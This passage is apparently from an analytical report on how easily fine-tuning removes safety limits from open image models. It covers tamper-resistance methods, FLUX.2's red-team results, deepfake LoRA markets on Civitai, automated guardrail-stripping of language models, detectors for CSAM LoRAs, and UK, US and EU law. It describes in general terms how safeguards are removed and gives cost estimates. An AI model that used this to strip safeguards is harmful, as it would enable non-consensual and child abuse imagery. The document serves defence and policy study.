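| Design | Tested on | Fine-tuning it faced | Effect on ordinary pictures | Effect on legitimate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, SDXL | Mostly 200 steps, up to 500 | FID 18.2, against 16.9 originally | Likeness up to 5% lower, higher in one test |
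| GIFT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Up to 2,500 steps | Close to the original, with some risk to similar-looking subjects | Works much better than with IMMA |
| Patronus | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 500 steps on up to 2,000 pictures | FID 23.6, against 23.4 originally | Not among its design goals |
| Detachable LoRA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ordinary training on cartoon pictures | FID 18.0, against 16.5 originally | Likeness 0.492, against 0.479 with a built-in safeguard |

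In each case the people who designed the method also tested it, and none of these papers compares ResAlign, GIFT and Patronus with one another.

### Testers try some routes, attackers need only one

Someone who wants to remove a limit can choose any pictures, any fine-tuning method and any budget, and needs only one combination to work. The real cost of removal is the cost of the cheapest route that succeeds. If $A$ is the set of all possible routes, $T$ is the smaller set that researchers have tried, and $C(a)$ is the cost of succeeding by route $a$, then

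$$\min_{a\in A}C(a)\ \le\ \min_{a\in T}C(a)$$

A test that breaks a defence gives an upper limit on the cost of removing it. Failed attempts don't establish a lower limit, because an untried method might work for less. Published figures for resistance will therefore tend to be too high, even when the researchers are careful and honest.

ResAlign's own results show how much the fine-tuning method can matter. When training simulated only full fine-tuning, 2.8% of the model's pictures were unsafe after full fine-tuning and 8.4% after LoRA. When training simulated only LoRA, the figures were 9.6% after full fine-tuning and 4.5% after LoRA. Simulating both gave 3.0% after full fine-tuning and 5.1% after LoRA.

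Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four other methods and found that protection weakened, and sometimes vanished, when the actual fine-tuning differed from the fine-tuning simulated during training. ResAlign was not among them, and it might do better because it simulates so many conditions.

Most tests on image models run for only a few hundred steps, which takes minutes or hours on one graphics card, so they can't show what someone could achieve in a week. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered language models with up to 10,000 steps. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* argues that a realistic test must let the attacker control the training settings and spend a certain budget. A policy paper, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), calls tamper-resistant safeguards for open models promising but still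 early-stage and technically demanding.

A developer has less to lose by trying such a defence than these doubts suggest. ResAlign takes about one GPU-hour on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and uses up to 56 GB of memory. FLUX.2 [dev] is roughly 30 times larger, so it would need more than twenty 80 GB GPUs if memory use grew in proportion. A hobbyist could not afford that, but it would be a small expense for a company that trains such models. Even a defence that only prevents accidental loss of safety limits would help the many people who fine-tune with no wish to remove them.

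### The safeguards in FLUX.2

FLUX.2 shows how a commercial developer approaches the problem. Black Forest Labs added safeguards at four stages.

Before training, the company filtered several categories of nude and pornographic pictures out of its data, along with known CSAM identified with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. After the main training, it fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both for written prompts and for requests to edit an uploaded picture. It released the models with filters and example code for an invisible watermark. It also watches for misuse and asks websites to take down services that break its rules.

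Only the first two safeguards are part of the weights. The others depend on users complying or on the company finding out when they don't. The full-sized model's licence requires filters or manual review. The 4-billion-parameter versions, which are the cheapest to fine-tune, have no such requirement because they are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside firm, to test its FLUX.2 models at early, intermediate and final stages of development, and published the results in February 2026. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, ranging from direct requests to disguised ones, and people judged whether each picture could count as non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the smaller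 [klein] models failed least.

This is good evidence that FLUX.2 is safer than its rivals when used without modification. But the company paid for the tests, and it reported failures relative to the worst model instead of as percentages, so "ten times fewer" could mean a fall from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%.

The comparison between stages of development is more useful for judging resistance to fine-tuning. Safety training after the main training cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, even though the company had already filtered those versions' training data. Much of the safety that Cinder measured must therefore come from changes to finished weights, a kind of limit that ordinary fine-tuning has often weakened.

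The tests did not cover modified versions of the models, but the company expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than other developers' and to increase the expertise, data and computing needed to remove them. That is plausible, since several rounds of safety training on filtered data could well be harder to undo than a single published edit. But AdvUnlearn's results show that resistance to adversarial prompts may not extend to further training.

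### How to test the company's expectation

The company could test whether fine-tuning accidentally weakens FLUX.2's safeguards, and it has already done most of the work. It would fine-tune the model on several harmless collections, such as watercolours or product photographs, and then have Cinder repeat the same 3,800 prompts. If the failure rate hardly changed, the safeguards would have passed a test that most published edits fail.

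The number of GPU-hours needed to deliberately remove a model's safeguards means little without a comparison. The best comparison would be the same model from just before its safety training. Approved testers would fine-tune both versions in the same ways until each reached the same failure rate, and record the effort required. Any difference would be the effort added by the safety training. Comparing FLUX.2 with a rival model would not separate the effects of safeguards from those of size and design.

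Each part of the company's expectation needs its own measurement:

- **Computing:** the GPU-hours needed, counting failed attempts.
- **Data:** the smallest number of pictures that works.
- **Expertise:** the success rate of people with different levels of experience who use only public guides and tools.

A harmless stand-in would have to take the place of CSAM, as in Creţu and colleagues' experiments. For example, Black Forest Labs could apply its safety training to golf balls and give outside researchers that version to work on. Only the company can do this properly, because it hasn't published its exact method.

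The testers should be people who didn't build the safeguard, and they should be free to choose their own methods. Under the standard Creţu and colleagues propose, they should keep raising the budget until the limit fails or the cost approaches that of training a new model. A separate run on something like the potter's glazes would show whether the safeguard makes legitimate fine-tuning harder.

A safeguard that only increases the computing needed to remove it would have to increase it greatly to matter. Even a hundredfold increase would raise the price of a 50-cent removal only to $50. A safeguard that required thousands of new pictures, or skills that few people have, could deter more people than a $50 price would.

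## Why most users do not need to train anything

The $50 price of training deters only people who have to train a LoRA themselves. Once the potter has a LoRA that draws her glaze, she can put the file on a public website, where anyone else who wants speckled blue-green bowls can download it. They need only a computer that can run the model, or a website that runs it for them.

The same is true of a derivative model that gets around a safety limit. An ordinary user's costs depend less on GPU-hours than on what others have already published.

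### How much people have published

Most published derivatives are unrelated to safety limits. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected records of 231,252 models that were on Civitai, the largest website for sharing altered image models, in January 2025. Of these, 9,948 were complete models and the rest were adapters, mostly LoRAs. Half of the models were tagged "character" and a third were tagged "anime". Several of the 30 most downloaded adapters add detail or correct badly drawn hands, although others are openly sexual.

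People also alter models that someone else has already altered. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the resulting family trees on Hugging Face, which hosts open models of all kinds, and shows one IBM language model with 146 documented descendants. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on the site are of models that have been altered at least twice. If someone removes a safety limit early in such a chain, people who build on that version will usually inherit the removal, whether or not they wanted it.

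The public files are only part of what people make. Civitai says its users trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024 (cited in Kamachee and colleagues), twice the number of adapters Wagner and Cetinic found there from more than two years of uploads. At least half of the 2024 LoRAs were therefore missing from the public listings, because their makers had kept them private, deleted them or shared them elsewhere.

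### Models of identifiable people

The best-known count of harmful derivatives comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study. It listed every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and counted each one as a deepfake model because an initial check showed that almost all of them were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a real person.

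Researchers found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths of the models were LoRAs. The "celebrity" tag covers many people who are hardly celebrities. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The finding that 96% of deepfake models depict women comes from a second, smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, and dropped copies and rarely downloaded files. They classified the remaining 15,349 by their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and none of the descriptions mentioned that person's consent. These made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives and 29% of the Flux ones, although Flux had been available for only a few months.

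Wagner and Cetinic reached nearly the same total by counting the adapters that Civitai's records flag as depicting a "person of interest". They found 33,804, or 15% of all adapters. The agreement is reassuring, but both counts rely on labels from the same website. Wagner and Cetinic also used three language models to identify the people depicted, and kept a name only if at least two models agreed, which left 8,243 different people. This method misses almost all private individuals because it can recognise only people with some public record.

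Hawkins and colleagues estimate that making such a model takes as few as 20 images, 24 GB of VRAM and around 15 minutes. They did not test this by training a model. The number of images comes from model descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and the memory and time come from online tutorials, including a video that advertises 15 minutes. Some of the most popular models used about 200 images. The estimate is still believable because it agrees with what companies publish about harmless fine-tuning. At 50 cents an hour, 15 minutes on a rented RTX 4090 costs about 13 cents, if the run works the first time.

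### What metadata can show

Hawkins and colleagues studied each file's metadata, meaning its tags, description, dates and download count. Metadata is good evidence of what people offer and roughly how popular it is, but much weaker evidence of what happens after a file is downloaded.

Download counts don't measure how many people use these files or how much they use them. One person may download fifty files, or the same file twice, and never use any of them, while another may make thousands of pictures with a single file. The two websites also count differently. Civitai shows downloads over a file's lifetime, while Hugging Face shows only the last month's.

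It is even harder to tell what people intended to do with the models. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave out the more explicit tags. We therefore can't tell from these percentages whether few or most people used the models for intimate imagery. Some fans might have wanted non-sexual pictures, such as an actor in a spacesuit.

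For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they couldn't check how realistic or sexual the output was. They also couldn't see privately shared models, and they expect the worst material, including CSAM, to circulate mostly in private.

A model of someone's face adds a subject that the original model couldn't draw well, which is not quite the same as removing safety limits. Some original models had no effective limit on sexual content to remove. The count shows how easily altered models spread, but not how many of them undo a developer's safeguard.

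### What sharing does to the price

If people split the cost of an altered model evenly, each would pay

$$\text{cost per user}=\frac{F}{N}+d$$

where $F$ is the full cost of making it, $N$ is the number of people who use it, and $d$ is what each of them spends on finding and running it. The celebrity models had an average of 433 downloads each. If a maker needs ten attempts at 50 cents, $F$ is $5, or about a cent per download. If a developer's safeguard made the job a hundred times more expensive, the share would rise to $1.15. For a file with 100,000 downloads, it would be half a cent.

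In practice, the maker pays the whole cost and gets very little back. Tips for all 34,439 celebrity models came to roughly $1,500, or about 4 cents per model. Most makers are in effect volunteers, and a volunteer who would spend $5 might not spend $500. Fine-tuning resistance could therefore still reduce what gets published, but only by discouraging everyone who might otherwise do the work.

A general limit is harder to protect than a person's likeness. A limit on a whole category of pictures has to be removed only once for each original model, and then anyone who can find the resulting file can use it. Each person's face needs its own model, so making tens of thousands of these files takes continuing effort from many people.

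Someone who can't find the right file can pay for one on Civitai by posting a "bounty", a public request that offers a reward for a model or a picture. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for a LoRA and 30% for finished images, and 84% ended with an award.

The average payment was $6.00 for requests involving adult content and $5.30 for the rest. Ghosh and colleagues call these lower bounds, because comments on the site suggest that some people also paid by other means. Six dollars is about twelve times the computing cost of a small LoRA, so the money mostly pays for someone else's time and skill. It is still a low price for a person who would otherwise have to learn to train a model. Of the 323 requests to depict a real person, 289 concerned women. Only 24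 of the 323 counted as adult content, but a file made for an innocent request can have other uses.

Filtered training data seems to have affected which models people chose to alter. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult-tagged derivatives on Civitai based on the first generation of Stable Diffusion, but only 186 based on the second, from whose training data Stability AI had filtered adult images. They found 19,015 based on the later SDXL.

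The small number of adult derivatives of the second generation overstates the success of filtering, because people made few other derivatives of it either. The ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report imply about 930 derivatives without adult tags, compared with some 76,000 for the first generation. Users complained that the new model was poor at celebrities, artists' styles and nudity, and many of them kept using the old one. The filter left people with few ready-made adult versions of the new model, but they still had the old one.

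### Tools with no limit to remove

Many people never download a model. Hugging Face hosts more than a million "Spaces", web pages that run a model for visitors, often for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined some popular Spaces for AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates online platforms.

The first sample was the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. A language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% checked the finished output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. These figures cover only what a Space's author wrote into its code, and a language model can misread code.

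The researchers then identified the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it to undress the person. Seven of the nine did so. The researchers did not disguise the request, so they did not test whether a disguised one would work on the other two.

Anyone using one of those seven models had no working limit to remove, so removal cost nothing. The test did not separate original models from altered ones. In some cases the original developer may never have added an effective limit, and in others someone may have removed it earlier, but the user would not notice the difference.

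Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors ask for. The Spaces recorded each request but returned an error message instead of a picture, and nothing on their pages advertised sexual content. In one week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A model that reads text and images sorted the requests, and people checked a sample.

The model classed 73% of the requests, or about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests. This differs sharply from the celebrity files on Civitai and suggests that counts based on famous names miss most of the people at risk. The researchers could not tell how many of the uploaded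 pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for such pages, because theirs carried no sexual branding. But the figure could also be too high. The pages never worked, so a visitor might have reworded the same request several times, and each version would count separately. The study protected visitors' privacy by keeping no identifying information, so it is impossible to tell how many people sent the requests. The sample was also small, covering one week on a few new pages. The study does show that people look for this on ordinary image-editing pages, without needing to know anything about models.

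People can also misuse hosted models. In late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of others without consent, up to 7,751 an hour, according to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues. A hosted service with weak checks can be at least as easy to misuse as a downloaded model, though its owner can tighten the checks for everyone at once.

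### Altered language models

With open language models, software can do most of the altering. By May 2026, people had used one automated tool to create more than 3,500 versions without the original safeguards, and those versions had been downloaded 13 million times. The tool's maker gave these figures to the Financial Times for a story that The Irish Times published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from a Meta model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The maker said he had altered a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

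Altered language models averaged about 3,700 downloads each, compared with 433 for celebrity image models. In both cases, a small number of makers produced models that were downloaded many more times, but the comparison supports little beyond that.

A chatbot that refuses a question often has the knowledge to answer it, so nobody has to supply new information. The same may be true of an image model whose weights were edited, but a model trained on filtered data needs new pictures, and collecting them is harder to automate.

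One altered chatbot can answer questions on many forbidden subjects, while a typical image LoRA adds a single person, object or style. That difference alone could explain why the language models have more downloads per file. The person who counted the altered language models also made the tool, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had no stake in a high number. The language-model figures are best taken as a warning of what could happen if altering image models became equally automatic, not as an estimate of how many altered image models exist.

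### Who can, who does and who only uses the results

Public debate often fails to distinguish between the people who could alter an image model, the people who do, and the people who use what they make. Nobody has counted any of these groups properly, so the table lists the nearest available figures. The number of visitors to "undressing" services comes from the research company Graphika, as cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

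| Group | Nearest figures | Why they don't count people |
|---|---|---|
| Could alter a model | About 3 million registered Civitai users in November 2024 | Many never train anything, and many capable people have no account |
| Do alter models | 2,804 uploaders of celebrity models; 446,000 LoRAs trained on Civitai in 2024 | The first leaves out private makers, and the second counts files of every kind |
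| Use the results | 14.9 million downloads of celebrity models; 24 million visitors to 34 undressing services in September 2023 | One person can download many files or visit several services, and a visitor may not make a picture |

The number of people who could run a small fine-tune is probably enormous, since it now takes little more than a bank card, a web browser and a few hours of reading. But almost all of them will never want to remove a limit, so their number is a poor measure of harm.

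The second group is much smaller, at least in public. One account uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while almost half of the uploaders shared only one. On average, each uploader's models had about 5,300 downloads. Even if each user had downloaded 100 files, there would have been around 149,000 users, or more than 50 per uploader, and the true ratio could be far higher.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but Wagner and Cetinic point out that copies remain on users' computers and can reappear on other websites.

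Counts of finished material are even weaker evidence of how it was made. In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation reported finding about 265 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024, a rise of 26,362%. So large an increase suggests a very low starting point. The figure also covers only videos, not still images, depends on what the charity's analysts found, and does not separate open models from hosted ones. It is strong evidence that such material has become easier to make, but it can't show how much of the change came from altered open models.

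The same problem affects reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but they also include written grooming guides and other material that no image model produced. A report may concern a single picture or a large collection, and it seldom shows whether the person responsible trained a model, downloaded one or typed a request into a website.

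## What hosting platforms, audits and laws can still control

Fine-tuning can undo a limit in an open model's weights for less than a dollar, but the person who does it is still subject to outside controls. They take the model under its developer's licence, usually look for altered versions on public websites, and may rent a graphics card. The law where they live also applies to what they make. These controls can make altered models harder to find and make it riskier to alter, share or use one, but they don't make training harder.

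### Licences

Black Forest Labs released its larger FLUX.2 models under a licence that allows free use only for research and personal purposes and forbids unlawful use. The licence can deter a business, which has a website, a payment account and customers to lose, but it is likely to deter few people who run the model privately at home.

If a derivative of FLUX.2 [dev] breaks the licence, Black Forest Labs can also ask websites hosting it to remove it, without having to show that the file is illegal. The company has a weaker case with the 4-billion-parameter versions, because their Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what images people may generate.

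### Hosting sites

Removing a file from a popular site can make thousands of people spend longer finding a copy, though it doesn't change what the file cost to make.

Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 after pressure from payment companies, which can stop a site from taking card payments. This gives them power over any site that sells something, but not over free forums or private chat groups that take no payments.

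A ban also has to be enforced. Black Forest Labs says that Hugging Face and Civitai keep improving their moderation of files such as LoRAs intended for NCII, but it gives no figures. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) reports that Civitai still relies on users and outsiders to flag harmful models. Civitai applies a form of concept erasure to its online image generator to prevent CSAM, but this doesn't affect LoRAs that people download and run on their own computers. Uploaders can also choose vaguer names and tags after a ban, so a fall in the number of labelled files may overstate how many have gone.

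Some of the files that Civitai removed soon reappeared elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Suriyakumar and colleagues also mention that LoRAs circulate on CivArchive, an archive of Civitai models. A determined person can therefore still find many of the removed files, but casual users are more likely to give up. There seem to be many casual users, because AI Forensics' test pages drew hundreds of sexual requests in a week without advertising anything sexual. So removing files from the best-known sites probably reduces their use, though the size of the reduction is unknown. Comparing downloads across several sites before and after a ban would give a partial answer, but it would miss private sharing.

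### Checking a file without making a picture

People usually test what a model can draw by asking it for pictures. A hosting site can't do this for CSAM, because generating it is illegal in the United States and many other countries, whatever the reason. In July 2026, a team from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn announced a testing method that doesn't require generating CSAM. Vinith Suriyakumar, who led the team, also led the 2024 study that found erased subjects returning after harmless fine-tuning.

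The method, Gaussian probing, examines how a LoRA changes the activity inside a model. The program loads the LoRA, feeds in pure random noise without a prompt and runs several rounds of noise removal. It records the activity in chosen layers but never decodes a picture. It then repeats this with fresh noise and takes an average:

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

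Here $\Delta$ is the LoRA, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ random grids, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $H^{(t)}$ is the activity in a layer at round $t$. The result, $\Phi$, is a list of numbers describing the altered model's average behavior. A simple classifier, trained on LoRAs whose content is known, then assigns each new file to a group.

Reading a LoRA's weights directly would be simpler than Gaussian probing, but the weights also contain traces of how someone trained the LoRA. For example, LoRAs for adult content on Civitai tend to change the model by larger amounts than other LoRAs do, so a classifier can succeed just by measuring the size of the changes. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this by rescaling the changes in every file to the same size. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random adult LoRA above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).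 After rescaling, the AUROC of a classifier that used raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

They also tested whether the method recognises a type of content or only the particular collection of pictures a LoRA was trained on. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, it could barely distinguish LoRAs trained on two different harmless collections but easily separated harmless from adult ones, which is the desired result. For SDXL, it seemed to rely on both the type of content and the particular collection.

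For the main test, the team obtained access through authorised organisations to LoRAs that offenders had made for CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. The classifier identified all of them. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the ordinary LoRAs for the two older models and 4.21% of those for FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged a few percent of the LoRAs for adult content, some of which might have been trained on abuse material.

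WebWire's press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* calls the method 100% accurate at finding such models. The samples are too small to show that it would stay that accurate on new files. With no misses among 18 files, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%, and with none among 74, it could be as high as 4%. The paper itself says the results don't show near-perfect detection in real use.

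False alarms would be a bigger practical problem. Suppose a site receives 10,000 new LoRAs for FLUX and ten of them were made for CSAM. At the measured rates, the classifier would catch all ten but also flag about 420 ordinary files, so roughly 98% of its warnings would be wrong. The site could still use it to decide which uploads to hold for review, leaving about 430 files to check instead of 10,000, but the reviewers couldn't settle a doubtful case by generating a picture.

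The experiments tested only whether someone had trained a LoRA directly on CSAM, although the press release describes a test of whether a model can produce it. They don't cover merged models, combinations of several LoRAs, or an original model that can already produce CSAM. A site also needs known examples to train the classifier, and few organisations can lawfully hold them.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that doesn't run the model at all. A LoRA's correction $BA$ can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

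$$BA=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of one pattern, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its direction. The method uses the strongest directions to infer what a LoRA was trained to draw, and needs no GPU. Multiplying the whole correction by a constant changes every $\sigma_i$ but not the directions, so the rescaling that caused errors in the other weight-based classifier shouldn't affect this one.

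Either check could run automatically when someone uploads a file, before anyone else can download it. Neither would affect files that people share privately.

### Rented hardware and training services

A company that rents out a bare machine typically knows who paid, how long they used it and where they connected from, but doesn't look at the pictures on it. A one-hour fine-tune looks like any other small job, and a rule aimed at very large training runs wouldn't cover it. The main deterrent is the bank card and account records, which could help the police once they suspect someone.

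Services that run the training have much more control, because customers upload their training pictures to them. Suriyakumar and colleagues used Thorn's Safer, a tool that matches known abuse images and classifies new ones, to clean the collections for their own experiments. A training service could scan uploads in the same way. A service that lets customers upload a finished LoRA and generate pictures with it can check the prompts and the results.

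These checks do not affect anyone who owns a suitable graphics card. They remove the easiest route for everyone else but leave harder ones, such as renting a bare machine and installing the software.

### British law

In 1994, before generative AI existed, the British Parliament extended the offences on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs". The lawyer Vicky Lankester explains in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that making, sharing or possessing a realistic AI-generated indecent image of a child is therefore treated like the same act with a photograph. Images that are clearly artificial can fall under a separate offence from 2009.

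The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also covers the tools. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply something designed for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it would cover a LoRA file designed for this purpose. A person could commit the offence by possessing such a file, even without generating or sharing a picture. According to the official text as it stood in August 2026, this offence had not yet come into force.

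The same Act extends an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to guides on creating such images. Written guides replace much of the skill that fine-tuning once required, so this change could make that skill harder to obtain. Another offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who run, maintain or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. Neither provision was in force in the August text.

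A tool offence could also prevent people from testing whether safeguards work. Under the Act's Technology Testing Defence, ministers can permit organisations to hold such tools for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what a model can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Creţu and colleagues had to study children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. An authorised tester might not need a stand-in, and could directly measure how much effort it takes to remove a limit.

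The rules on images of adults have changed faster. After people used Grok to undress women and children in pictures, the UK government quickly brought existing plans into force, The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reported in January 2026. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, became an offence on 6 February under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

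Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for this use. People have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. Possessing the tool is not an offence under this section, although possessing one for CSAM is an offence. Enforcement is at an early stage, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the new offence.

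Under both tool offences, a hosting site is not liable for a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This protects sites that host millions of files, but it gives them little reason to run audits, since an audit would reveal files they would then have to remove, and without one they can wait for someone to complain.

### American and European law

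The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act doesn't cover models, so a LoRA of someone's face can stay online after the site has taken down the pictures people made with it. The British government describes a similar 48-hour duty in its overarching factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

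Regulation 2026/1744 amended the European Union's AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

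Negotiators agreed in May that the ban would apply to anyone who markets a system for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban also applies to deployers, which the AI Act defines as people or organisations that use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover private users at home, though national criminal law may still apply to them.

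It is less clear how the European ban applies to a LoRA file on its own. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, and a LoRA is only part of a model. The ban applies much more clearly to a website that loads the file and offers to undress people in uploaded photographs.

| Law | Person who alters a model | Person who shares it | Site that hosts it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on tools for CSAM | Covered, even without sharing | Covered | Exempt until it knows, then must remove promptly | Passed, but not in force in the August 2026 text |
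| UK offence on tools for intimate images | Covered, even without sharing | Covered | Exempt until it knows, then must remove promptly | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Not covered for the model, only for published images | Must remove reported images, not models | Removal duty since May 2026 |
| EU ban in the AI Act | Covered if they market a system | Probably covered if they offer a working system | Unclear for files, clearer for tools it offers itself | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

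The British offences are the only ones in the table that clearly apply to a person who alters a model in private. Private training is the hardest to detect, so prosecutors will probably bring charges mostly when the police already have someone's computer. But for a volunteer who earns about 4 cents from sharing a file, even a small chance of prison is a much stronger deterrent than the cost of training.

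### The dispute over open models

Researchers have a strong case for open release, because outsiders need a model's weights to fine-tune it, inspect it or run Gaussian probing on it. Without open models, there would be almost no independent evidence on whether safety limits last.

Open models also let people teach a model things its developer neglected. For example, researchers trained models on the Gaúcho culture of southern Brazil. Someone restoring old family photographs can work at home without sending them to a company. Black Forest Labs argues that open release helps competition and lets anyone from a "kitchen table" startup to a large enterprise build new tools. The company benefits if governments agree. In February 2026, it called itself the only European and American lab releasing frontier open image models, but NVIDIA has since released one.

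People who want tighter limits on release point out that nobody can recall a model once it is public. Each new release also lets people who want to misuse it make better pictures than older models could. Developers often answer that similar models are already available, so one more adds little risk. Black Forest Labs made this kind of comparison when it tested FLUX.2 against its rivals. The comparison is fair for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

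Controls on altered models avoid some of this conflict because they leave the original available, but they still affect lawful users. Civitai's ban removes a LoRA that an actor made of her own face as well as those made by strangers. A false alarm may delay a file from an artist who draws lawful adult scenes. Researchers may avoid a subject if they are unsure whether a legal defence for testing covers them.

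The low price of fine-tuning reduces this burden. The actor can retrain her LoRA for about 50 cents and keep it on her own computer, so the ban mainly stops her from sharing it publicly. The same is true of most private and artistic uses. People who want to publish their work or can't train a model themselves lose more.

What developers must do depends largely on which safeguards courts and regulators accept as "reasonable". A tool sold for undressing people in images is easy to judge under either the British or the European rules. A general image editor that will undress people on request is harder to judge, and most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested did this. A careful developer can comply and still publish the weights if filtering the training data and doing safety training before release are enough. But if the safeguards must also survive deliberate fine-tuning, no published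 method for image models has been shown to meet that standard.
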